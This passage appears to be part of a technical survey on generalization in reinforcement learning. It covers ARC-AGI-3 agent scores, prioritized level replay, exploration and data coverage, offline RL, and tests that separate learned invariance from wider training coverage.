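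An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. The agent can carry what it learns from one level to the next, but there are no unscored practice games. If we treat a whole game as one long episode, this is a zero-shot test in which exploratory actions count against the score. The Foundation tested each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

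Most of the agents are large language models, which play by reading the grid and replying with an action. Their scores rose quickly during 2026. These are official results on private games, in percent:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
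| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported the July score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and Faisal (2026) reported the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps the model's internal reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two changes. Much of the shortfall in the standard setup thus comes from lost memory rather than an inability to understand new games.

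ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels when it could keep its reasoning. This is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a small amount of play. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

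Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. The Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all of them by replaying human play, just as the Brute could replay its best sequence in Atari. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99 percent with a more general approach, in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program and checks the program's predictions against what happens, but this result has no held-out split. Without that approach, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on private ones. The public games are easier by design, so the difference can't be attributed to generalization alone.

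### Testing language-model agents across environments

A harness is the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and instructions. Its designer can overfit it to particular games without changing the model's weights. To test this, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then ran them on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

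*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. That conclusion seems too strong for this pair of results, since neither game is named among the three targets. The harness apparently helped with some new games and not others.

A competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware tests complete agents across environments. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. While playing, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The model's weights are not updated on the test games.

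One submission switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. This tests a trained language-model agent on held-out games, but a single overall score can't show how much that training contributed. Frieder attributes the performance to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any one component.

### When the training contexts are unknown

In a Procgen experiment, the researcher can list every training level. But a language model has learned from a large collection of text, code and images, and often from later training tasks, which its developer may not disclose. Without knowing the training contexts, we can't calculate a generalization gap or tell whether a test game requires interpolation or extrapolation.

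Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorizing them, as long as they don't leak. But a developer could still train on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how, when answers are easy to check, a model can generate new tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, potentially millions of times. The training tasks may then cover the task space so densely that a private task is close to one the model has already practised.

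The Foundation believes this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static grid puzzles. Part of its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt presented the colours only as numbers and didn't name the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on data from the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles.

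The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is meant for general-purpose models that have had no special preparation for its games. Outsiders can't fully verify this for a model whose training data is secret. Making the private games differ from the public ones helps, because a developer who generates variations on the public games will miss many of the private mechanics.

Holding out environments during reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either. If a researcher trains a language model on ten text games and holds out chess, the model will already have read about chess, so the test doesn't measure performance in an unfamiliar game. It can still measure transfer if the researcher tests the model before and after the reinforcement learning. If its success rate on a set of chess problems rises from 30 to 45 percent, and a control model given the same amount of unrelated training doesn't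 improve, then practice on the other games probably caused the gain.

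## How varied training data raises test scores

When an agent does better on new levels, the cause may be more varied training data rather than a better way of learning from it. Coverage is how much of the range of test situations the training data already contain. A new algorithm can increase coverage without anyone adding a level, for instance by making the agent wander more in the levels it has. Testing the effect of variety therefore requires holding something else fixed:

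| What becomes more varied | Example | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The contexts | 2,000 training levels instead of 200 | Total training steps |
| The choice among contexts | More practice on some levels than others | The set of levels and total steps |
| The states visited | Exploring squares off the best route | The set of levels and total steps |
| The stored data | Recordings from more levels | Number of recorded steps |

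### More contexts

An agent trained on more levels is more likely to have seen one similar to a given test level. Cobbe and colleagues needed up to 10,000 levels in Procgen, but *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* found that about 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid, where levels are more alike.

Once the training data covers a wide enough range of environments, adding more does little to raise test scores. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trained a navigation policy on 3,600 hours of data from 153 locations. In places it had not seen, the policy performed almost as well as one that had also trained on data from those places.

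In some games, training on a few levels may be enough for a model to generalize to new ones. *Witness* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on puzzle games with a fixed set of levels, then tested it on different boards with the same rules. The improvement carried over to the new boards in four games, and the gap between the training levels and the new boards did not grow with training. The study concludes that varying the rules matters more than varying the levels. But good transfer from a fixed set doesn't rule out a benefit from more levels.

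### Prioritized level replay

Training programs usually pick each level with equal probability, which is called uniform sampling. Prioritized level replay instead repeats the levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most. It needs only each level's seed and works with any learning algorithm. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, training on a fixed set of levels goes as follows:

1. The program decides whether to pick a new level or repeat an old one. The chance of a repeat equals the share of training levels already visited, so after 50 of 200 levels it is 25 percent.
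2. For a repeat, the program picks a level according to its score and how long ago the agent last played it.
3. The agent plays one episode, and the program gives the level a new score.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the new experience as usual.

The score measures how wrong the value function was during the episode. At each step, the error is

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

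where *V* is the predicted return from a state. The error is positive if the step turned out better than predicted. The score is the average over the episode of

|*δ*ₜ + *γλδ*ₜ₊₁ + (*γλ*)²*δ*ₜ₊₂ + …|

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. A level that the agent always solves soon has a low score. So does one that it always fails, because the value function learns to expect failure. High scores tend to come from levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

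The program ranks the levels by score, with the highest first. It then combines two probabilities:

*P* = (1 − *ρ*) × *P*(score) + *ρ* × *P*(staleness)

*P*(score) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/*β*), and *P*(staleness) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. The second part is necessary because an old score describes an earlier version of the policy. Here is an example with three levels and *ρ* = 0.1:

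| Level | Rank | Episodes since last played | Chance if *β* = 1 | Chance if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| B | 2 | 5 | 27% | 3% |
| C | 3 | 14 | 23% | 7% |

The Procgen experiments used *β* = 0.1, so the top-ranked level got about 90 percent of the repeats until another level overtook it.

With 200 levels and 25 million steps per game, prioritized replay raised PPO's test return by an average of 28 percent. In BigFish it almost tripled the return, from 3.7 to 10.9. The other 15 games improved by about 17 percent on average, though Maze did not improve. A method that distorts the training images raised the average return by 30 percent alone and by 76 percent when combined with prioritized replay.

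The choice of levels can matter more than their number. In a difficult MiniGrid task, an agent trained with prioritized replay on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than one trained by sampling uniformly from about 4 billion. The method received no information about difficulty, but it gradually moved the agent towards harder levels.

Researchers still build on the method. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies it inside a world model learned from recorded Procgen data. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same rule to choose which levels to replay.

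### How the choice of levels affects memorization

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that prioritized replay also makes the network memorize less about individual levels. Suppose two levels look the same at the start, but the goal is nearer in one. The value function can predict both returns exactly only if the network recognizes the level. A very low prediction error on a level can therefore be a sign of memorization, and prioritized replay trains the agent less often on levels with low error.

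Garcin and colleagues measured memorization by the mutual information between the level's identity and the network's internal representation. This is the amount by which seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about which level the agent is in. It matters because of an earlier theoretical result:

generalization gap ≤ √(2*D*² × *MI* / *n*)

Here *MI* is the mutual information between the policy and the training levels, *n* is the number of levels, and *D* is the width of the range of possible returns. Halving *MI* lowers this limit as much as doubling *n* with *MI* held fixed.

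To estimate the mutual information, the team trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the network's representation of a single image. With 200 Procgen levels, guessing would be right 0.5 percent of the time:

| How the program chose levels | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 49% |
| Prioritized replay, using value error | 34% |
| Choosing levels directly for low mutual information | 23% |

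Higher mutual information went with a larger generalization gap across games and methods. The third method had the smallest gap, but this did not make up for how much it lowered training scores. Prioritized replay improved training scores slightly and test scores much more, so faster learning doesn't explain most of its benefit.

The difference between BigFish and Maze fits this account. In BigFish, prioritized replay and its variants reduced the classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to below 20 percent, and test scores rose. Many BigFish levels look alike, and Garcin and colleagues suggest that the program gave less practice on the few with a recognizable background. In Maze, accuracy stayed above 80 percent however the program chose levels. The agent sees the whole maze at every step and needs the layout to find the cheese, so it can't ignore what identifies the level.

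### States that the best route skips

An agent that trains only on the best route through a level learns little about the rest of it. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates this with an empty 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts training four steps from the goal, along one edge, but is tested from the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best training route never visits that corner.

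The agent stores a separate value for every square and action in a table, so it can't apply what it learns in one square to another. Anything it knows about the test corner must come from having been there. The team compared two ways of exploring. One takes a random action with a small probability. The other always takes the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(log *t* / *N*(*s*, *a*))

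where *t* is the number of steps so far, *N* is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. An action tried 4 times gets ten times the bonus of one tried 400 times. Both agents quickly learned the best route in training, but only the one with the bonus reliably found the best route from the test corner. This gain is entirely due to coverage.

In a 2023 study, Weltevrede and colleagues tested the same idea with a neural network in their four-room grid. They trained DQN from 40 starting situations for 500,000 steps and kept all of its experience for training. The agents differed only in how long their rate of random actions took to fall, which ranged from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. Training scores hardly differed, but the agents that explored for longer did better from new starting squares.

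Longer exploration also helped when the doorways were in positions that never occurred in training. The agent could not have reached these situations while exploring, so direct coverage cannot explain the improvement.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, using a cross-shaped grid in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of four training contexts has a different background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. On the best routes, colour alone determines the correct move. But if the agent also visits the other ends in each context, every colour appears with every correct move, so colour no longer predicts the move. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training contexts but failed on a white background, a colour not used in training. An agent that had trained on more of each context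 did much better on white.

In Explore-Go, a separate policy starts each training episode by exploring for a random number of steps, ignoring reward. The main agent then takes over, treats its current position as the start of the episode, and learns only from the steps that follow. In the four-room grid, with 200 training contexts, Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on contexts that training could not reach. The exploration steps counted toward the total in this comparison, so the main agent did better despite learning from less data.

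Two other DQN agents explored more of the grid than the baseline but generalized worse than the agent with Explore-Go, and their value estimates were less accurate. An agent that only passes through a square may not learn what happens if it acts well from there, whereas Explore-Go makes the agent solve the task from the squares it reaches. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of accurate values from that of wider exploration. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a particular state. The first version of the work, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported mixed results on Procgen.

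Jiang and colleagues had more success on Procgen with EDE, a method that explores where several estimates of an action's value disagree. It aims to ignore uncertainty that more experience can't remove, such as not knowing which level the agent is in. After 25 million steps on 200 training levels, EDE's interquartile mean score on new levels was more than twice that of the same kind of agent without these changes. Exploring by total uncertainty worked much less well. Better exploration can also speed up learning on the training levels, so EDE's gain doesn't measure the effect of coverage alone.

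### Recordings from more levels

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. Mediratta and colleagues compared several offline methods with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. With a million steps of expert play from 200 levels of each Procgen game, behaviour cloning beat the offline reinforcement learning methods on both training and new levels. It also did best on new levels when half the data came from a weaker player. All the offline methods did worse than PPO, which collected its own experience.

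When trained and tested on the same single level, most methods matched PPO in most games, so the difficulty came from learning many levels at once and generalizing to others.

They then varied the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 and, separately, the amount of data. More levels significantly improved every method's scores on new levels, but more data did not. A million steps from 200 levels already averages 5,000 steps per level, so another expert run through one of those levels probably repeats much of the existing data.

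Generalization also depends on where the recorded data are sparse. Offline methods are often pessimistic, meaning they deliberately underestimate the value of actions that the data don't show. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove that even extreme pessimism need not harm generalization if it is equal across equivalent situations. For example, lowering the value of every action by 10 doesn't change which one ranks highest. Mild pessimism can do more harm if it is uneven, as when a robot arm has plenty of data in one orientation and little in another. In their experiments with such an arm, the best remedy was to train the policy to behave consistently in rotated copies of the same situation, which worked better than adding the copies to the data and training as usual.

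Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline agents often fail because they end up in states outside their training data. They also found that data covering more states can help, even when the recorded behaviour is worse.

Varied examples also helped language models in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026). Models first learned to imitate either varied or similar solutions chosen from the same pool, then received the same reinforcement learning. On types of problem missing from the imitation data, one 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem solved 16.9 percentage points more when trained on varied rather than similar solutions. The later reinforcement learning did include those types, so this comparison was not zero-shot. But the advantage also held on problems harder than any in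 either stage of training.

### PPO and behaviour cloning in visual navigation

An agent that learns by trial and error collects varied data partly through its mistakes. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO with behaviour cloning in a simulator of indoor scenes, where the agent must reach a point given by its distance and direction. Both methods trained on 2,000 start-goal pairs in each of four scenes. PPO learned from its own attempts, while behaviour cloning learned from the shortest paths.

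Behaviour cloning succeeded on about 96 percent of the training pairs. PPO did better than behaviour cloning on new pairs in the same scenes, with a success rate of 96.75 percent, and in 14 new scenes. Song then gave behaviour cloning the shortest paths for another 2,000 pairs per scene. It nearly matched PPO on a measure that gives less credit for longer routes (a successful 10-metre route counts for 0.8 if the shortest is 8 metres), but it still reached the goal much less often.

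Song attributes this to PPO combining pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes. A simpler possible explanation is that PPO's training included getting out of dead ends and away from walls, while the extra demonstrations were all shortest paths and so contained few recoveries from mistakes. Training behaviour cloning on good routes that start where PPO went wrong would help separate the two explanations. Without such a test, Song's claim that PPO would keep its advantage even if behaviour cloning had unlimited demonstrations seems too strong.

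### When more variety does not help

Learning more levels usually takes more training steps, so an agent with a fixed number of steps may learn each level less well, although this did not happen in every Procgen game.

*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added recordings from other tasks to a dataset that already worked well. Every offline method it considered got worse, with performance falling by more than half on a simulated humanoid. A standard algorithm without the usual offline safeguards improved, so the added data contained something useful, and the damage came from how the offline methods handled the mixture.

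Extra levels can also teach the wrong task. Garcin and colleagues built MiniGrid caves in which moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Several methods for generating new levels did not preserve this pattern. Their agents had a small generalization gap, but only because they did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels. The team's generator learned from 512 original levels and mostly preserved the pattern. Its agent earned 1.25 times the test return of the next-best method.

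Varying one factor in training may not help agents generalize to another. When Song increased the number of training scenes from one to four, both PPO and behaviour cloning did better in new scenes but worse on new routes through familiar ones. Song suggests that the agents learned to cope with more varied surroundings but learned each layout less well. Similarly, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) found that training on more varied tasks helped agents transfer to new ones but made it harder for them to keep learning as the tasks changed.

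## How to tell learned invariance from wider coverage

An agent that does well on new backgrounds may have learned to ignore backgrounds, or it may have trained on similar ones. Both explanations fit the same training score, test score and generalization gap. Only tests on backgrounds unlike those in training can distinguish the two.

### A corridor with two background colours

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and can see a goal at one end. In training, the goal is on the left when the background is red and on the right when it is blue. An ordinary test uses new corridors that follow the same pattern. These are the success rates of three possible agents, in percent:

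| What the agent learned | Ordinary test | Colours swapped | Green background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal, whatever the colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A direction for each colour | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| A direction for each pair of colour and goal position, after training on all four pairs | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Only the agent that ignores colour is invariant to it. The agent that maps each colour to one direction fails when the colours swap sides. The agent that memorized all four pairs passes the swapped test because it saw those scenes in training, but it has to guess when the background is green.

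If an agent has trained on many colours, success on a new one is weak evidence that it has learned to ignore colour, since a new shade of green may closely resemble one from training. The test colour therefore has to lie outside the trained range.

Varied data can also teach an agent to be invariant. In Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped grid, for instance, colour no longer predicted the correct move once the agent saw more of each context.

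### The case for coverage

In Procgen, PPO closes its generalization gap once it has enough training levels, although it has no special mechanism for ignoring irrelevant features. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, found a similar result with backgrounds in 14 DM Control tasks. Every method they tested had trouble with new photographs after training with a single photograph as the background, but even plain SAC lost little of its score on new videos after training with a grayscale video.

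Both cases used SAC, so the more varied background is the likely reason. In the video version, each copy of the environment played at least 1,000 frames from four or five clips. All the clips showed driving scenes, so the test clips probably looked much like the training clips. The gap was considerably larger with colour videos.

### The case for invariance

The best evidence for learned invariance comes from comparing methods that train on the same environments but perform differently on new ones. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) divide the training environments into domains, such as mazes with red keys and mazes with green keys. Their method, *Invariant Policy Optimization* (IPO), looks for a representation of the observations that allows one policy to be optimal in every domain. If red means "left" in one domain and "right" in another, a policy based on colour can't be optimal in both.

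IPO trains a separate policy for each domain, but the agent acts on the average of these policies. Training updates one domain's policy at a time to raise the average policy's return in that domain, while the other policies stay fixed. Under some technical assumptions, a point where no such update can raise the return corresponds to an invariant policy. Training isn't guaranteed to reach such a point.

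Sonar and colleagues tested IPO on the linear control problem in which Song and colleagues had studied observational overfitting. The controller saw 20 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones, which depended on the state in a different way in each domain. These are the costs in new domains (lower is better), where a controller that saw only the true state would score 32.1:

| Training domains | Gradient descent | Two-layer controller | IPO |
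|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 75.3 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

IPO did better with three domains than gradient descent did with ten, so wider coverage can't explain its advantage. Coverage still mattered, since going from two domains to ten lowered gradient descent's cost by 29, about as much as switching to IPO with ten domains did.

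In a second test, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained on 48 small mazes with red or green keys and was then tested with grey keys. The program encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey is well outside the trained range. PPO and IPO both scored 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 and PPO 0.80. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.12 for PPO and 0.03 for IPO, so these results are stronger evidence that IPO is more consistent than that it scores higher on average.

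In a third test, a simulated robot had to open doors with much stiffer hinges than in training. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO used the outside of the hook in three of five. At the highest hinge friction, IPO opened 81 percent of doors and PPO 78 percent, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Friction affects the task, so any gain comes from a more robust technique rather than from ignoring an irrelevant feature.

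Averaging several policies might also reduce overfitting by itself. Comparing IPO with the average of separately trained policies would show how much of the gain comes from IPO's training procedure.

### Two ways to use an altered image

Image augmentation alters training images, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring them. A training program can add the altered images to the data and learn from them in the usual way, which widens coverage. It can also penalize the policy for responding differently to the original and the altered image:

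loss = usual loss + *λ* × difference between *π*(*o*) and *π*(*g*(*o*))

Here *o* is the original image, *g* is the alteration and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty directly encourages equal outputs for the original and altered images. In Weltevrede and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, a similar requirement worked better than adding rotated copies to the data.

With data augmentation, the network trains only on the changes the designer chose. A policy that gives equal outputs for red, blue and yellow versions of a scene may still respond differently when a video plays in the background. Equal outputs are evidence of invariance only if they also hold for changes that the augmentation did not include.

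Augmentation helps most when it resembles the change in the test. Grigsby and Qi's random colour changes, for example, helped much more with new body colours than with camera changes.

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) suggest why cropping works well in DM Control even with distracting backgrounds. The robot is always in the centre of the image, so cropping keeps the robot and removes some of the background, without necessarily teaching the network to ignore the rest. Flipping and rotating keep the whole background, and they did no better than a simple baseline without augmentation.

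To test this explanation, they moved the robot off-centre, or zoomed out so that more background remained after cropping. These are normalized scores averaged over two tasks:

| Augmentation | Robot in the centre | Robot off-centre | Zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Flip | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Cropping lost its advantage, as the explanation predicts. Tomar and colleagues call the drop drastic, but that word seems too strong given that there were only two tasks and the uncertainty ranged from 0.07 to 0.14.

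### Behavioural metrics under re-evaluation

Some methods try to learn invariance by deciding which observations should count as similar. A behavioural metric treats two observations as close if they lead to similar rewards now and similar situations later:

*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = |*r*₁ − *r*₂| + *γ* × (distance between what follows *x*₁ and what follows *x*₂)

The distance *d* is zero if the same robot pose appears against two backgrounds and the agent acts the same way in both. The method trains an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, so that distances between its outputs match *d*. If they matched perfectly, the encoder would ignore the background.

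The metric can fail if the agent already responds to the background. Luo and colleagues give an example in which two actions are equally good in the long run but one gives its reward sooner. An optimal policy could choose one action against a red background and the other against a blue one. The immediate rewards then differ, so the metric treats the two images as different. An older metric that compares every possible action avoids this problem, but it is much harder to compute.

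Tomar and colleagues compared DBC, a metric method, with a simpler agent on six DM Control tasks with distracting backgrounds. The simpler agent is SAC with two extra training tasks, predicting the reward and predicting the encoder's next output. It did better than DBC, which has both tasks plus the metric. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because DBC's scores came from its original paper and DBC used a different type of prediction model.

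Luo and colleagues ran a larger comparison themselves. They tested five metric methods against SAC and DeepMDP, which also predicts rewards and its encoder's next output, in 370 combinations of task and noise. In six of the tasks, the agent saw physical measurements mixed with irrelevant random numbers. The table shows average returns on these tasks, with and without layer normalization, which rescales the encoder's outputs:

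| Method | Uses a metric? | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalization more than doubled DeepMDP's return and brought it level with SimSR, the best metric method on these tasks. SimSR already includes another kind of normalization and depends heavily on predicting its encoder's next output. Much of SimSR's success therefore seems to come from parts that don't need a metric.

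On the image tasks, a metric-learning method called RAP most often performed best. But Luo and colleagues ran it with the settings from its published code, and they note that one of those settings almost disables metric learning.

### Measuring what the encoder ignores

Returns give only indirect evidence about what an agent ignores. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the gap that depends on how much a distractor changes the encoder's output. If the starting states and dynamics stay the same, the limit is

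gap ≤ *L*ᵣ*L*ₚ*ϱ* × (1 − *γ*ᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − *γ*)

Here *ϱ* is the largest change in the encoder's output when a distractor alters the image of a state. *L*ₚ limits how quickly the action changes with that output, *L*ᵣ limits how quickly the reward changes with the action, and the episode has *T* + 1 steps. With *L*ᵣ = *L*ₚ = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and a long episode, *ϱ* = 0.01 allows a gap of up to about 1. Lyu and colleagues conclude that reducing *ϱ* matters most for closing the gap.

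The proof compares the agent's actions with and without the distractor along the same sequence of states. In practice, a different action usually leads to a different next state, so errors can build up in a way the formula doesn't account for. A small *ϱ* also doesn't guarantee a good policy. An encoder that produces the same output for every image has a *ϱ* of zero, but it leaves the agent unable to tell images apart.

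Luo and colleagues use a measure that accounts for this, called the denoising factor. They record how far the encoder's output moves on average when only the noise changes (*P*), and how far apart its outputs are for two observations drawn at random (*N*):

denoising factor = (*N* − *P*) / (*N* + *P*)

An encoder scores 1 if it removes all the noise but still distinguishes states, and 0 if changing the noise moves its output as far as switching to a random observation does. With *P* at 1 and *N* at 4, the score is 0.6.

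The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparing agents that behave differently can mislead. Luo and colleagues therefore used one type of SAC agent to collect all the data and trained separate encoders on it. Encoders trained only on a metric removed some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next output. Adding a metric to that prediction task generally did not improve the result.

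This is good evidence that these metric methods, as currently built, add little invariance of their own. It doesn't rule out better metrics, and the study covers only continuous control tasks. The factor also measures the encoder rather than the policy's actions, and a policy could ignore a change in the encoder's output or overreact to it.

### Features that identify a level

An agent that ignores the background can still recognize a training level by its layout, as Bertran et al. point out in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Suppose only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. An agent that recognizes this level can take a running jump without seeing where it will land, because it has learned that the landing spot is safe.

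They call this speed-running, after players who memorize a game to finish it as fast as possible. Speed-running earns more reward on the training levels than a cautious policy that would also work on new ones. Giving the policy memory makes speed-running harder to avoid, because the past observations that reveal hidden facts, such as velocity, can also reveal which level it is in.

Their method, the instance agnostic policy ensemble (IAPE), splits the training levels into groups and gives each group its own policy on top of a shared network. The average of these policies chooses every action during training, which discourages tricks that work in only one group. They trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames. The maximum return is 10, and the last column shows how far each agent's action probabilities on new levels differ from those of an agent trained on unlimited levels:

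| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Difference from the unlimited-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | 0.57 |
| Penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 | 0.19 |
| Same penalty, with parts of the image covered | 9.36 | 7.99 | 0.15 |
| IAPE | 9.54 | 8.23 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | – |

On training levels that both agents solved, the unlimited-level agent took an average of almost five more steps than the baseline. This fits the idea that the baseline speed-runs, although the difference varied widely between levels.

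Penalizing large weights cut the measured difference from the agent trained on unlimited levels by two-thirds but didn't improve the return on new levels. Overconfidence raises this measure sharply, so it may fall simply because a policy becomes less certain. It therefore can't replace a test that changes only an irrelevant feature.

IAPE's gain could also come partly from coverage. A version in which each group's own policy collected the experience did worse on new levels, and the choice of policy affects which states the agent visits even when the levels are the same.

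### Gains from searching a new maze

In Maze and Heist, an agent needs the layout to find its way, and the layout also identifies the level. Zisselman and colleagues argue that methods based on invariance therefore fail in these games. They compared two such methods with ExpGen, which explores when its ensemble disagrees. UCB-DrAC uses augmentation to make the policy's outputs consistent, and IDAAC trains the network to discard misleading features. These are scores on new levels after training on 200:

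| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

IDAAC helped a lot in BigFish and Plunder, where colours vary but the right behaviour stays the same. In Heist, both invariance methods scored 3.5, the same as a policy that gets no input from the screen. IDAAC's generalization gap in Maze was small mainly because its training score was only 6.4, compared with 9.1 for PPO.

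These results show that invariance isn't enough in Maze and Heist, but it can still be useful there because an agent has to recognize a wall whatever its colour. The agent that memorized mazes with invisible walls lacked relevant information, so we can learn little from that experiment about ignoring irrelevant features.

ExpGen searches for a place where its policies agree. This can raise the score without making the ensemble more invariant, and without any training level that contains the route through the new maze. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the Maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, so most of the gain came from purposeful exploration. Training ExpGen's eleven networks takes far more experience than training PPO, but PPO reached only 5.8 in Maze even with twice its usual training.

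Sampling actions instead of always taking the most probable one can also raise the score without changing the network or its training data, as it did for Keshari's Miner agents.

### What a convincing claim needs

A study that credits a higher score to learned invariance needs five controls:

- **Equal contexts and steps.** Every method trains on the same contexts for the same number of steps, counting all the networks it uses.
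- **An augmentation-only baseline.** One agent gets the same altered images without the new method.
- **A held-out factor.** The irrelevant feature takes a value well outside its trained range, such as a new kind of background.
- **A reversed correlation.** A feature that predicted the right action in training predicts the wrong one in the test.
- **A direct measure.** The researcher changes only the irrelevant feature and records how much the action probabilities change, then checks that they still respond to relevant features.

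Tomar and colleagues show why the augmentation baseline matters. SPR, an Atari method that combines augmentation with predicting its encoder's next output, did no better than a simple agent once they removed the augmentation. But training collapsed when they added augmentation alone to the algorithm SPR builds on, so the comparison is informative only if the baseline trains successfully.

| Study | Equal contexts and steps | Augmentation-only baseline | Held-out factor | Reversed correlation | Direct measure |
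|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly, with new videos of the same kind | No | Yes, for the encoder |
| Sonar and colleagues | Equal domains | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bertran and colleagues | Yes | Only combined with a weight penalty | No | No | Partly, by comparison with a better-trained agent |
| Zisselman and colleagues | Equal levels, but more networks | Yes | No | No | No |

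None of the four studies has all five controls. IPO has the strongest evidence of invariance, because it did better on new distractors than other methods trained on the same domains. ExpGen needs fewer of these controls, since Zisselman and colleagues credit exploration for its gains in Maze and Heist.

Moving the coin in CoinRun comes close to reversing the correlation, but an agent that runs right can still touch the coin by accident. A full reversal would put the coin at the left end, where running right always takes the agent away from it.
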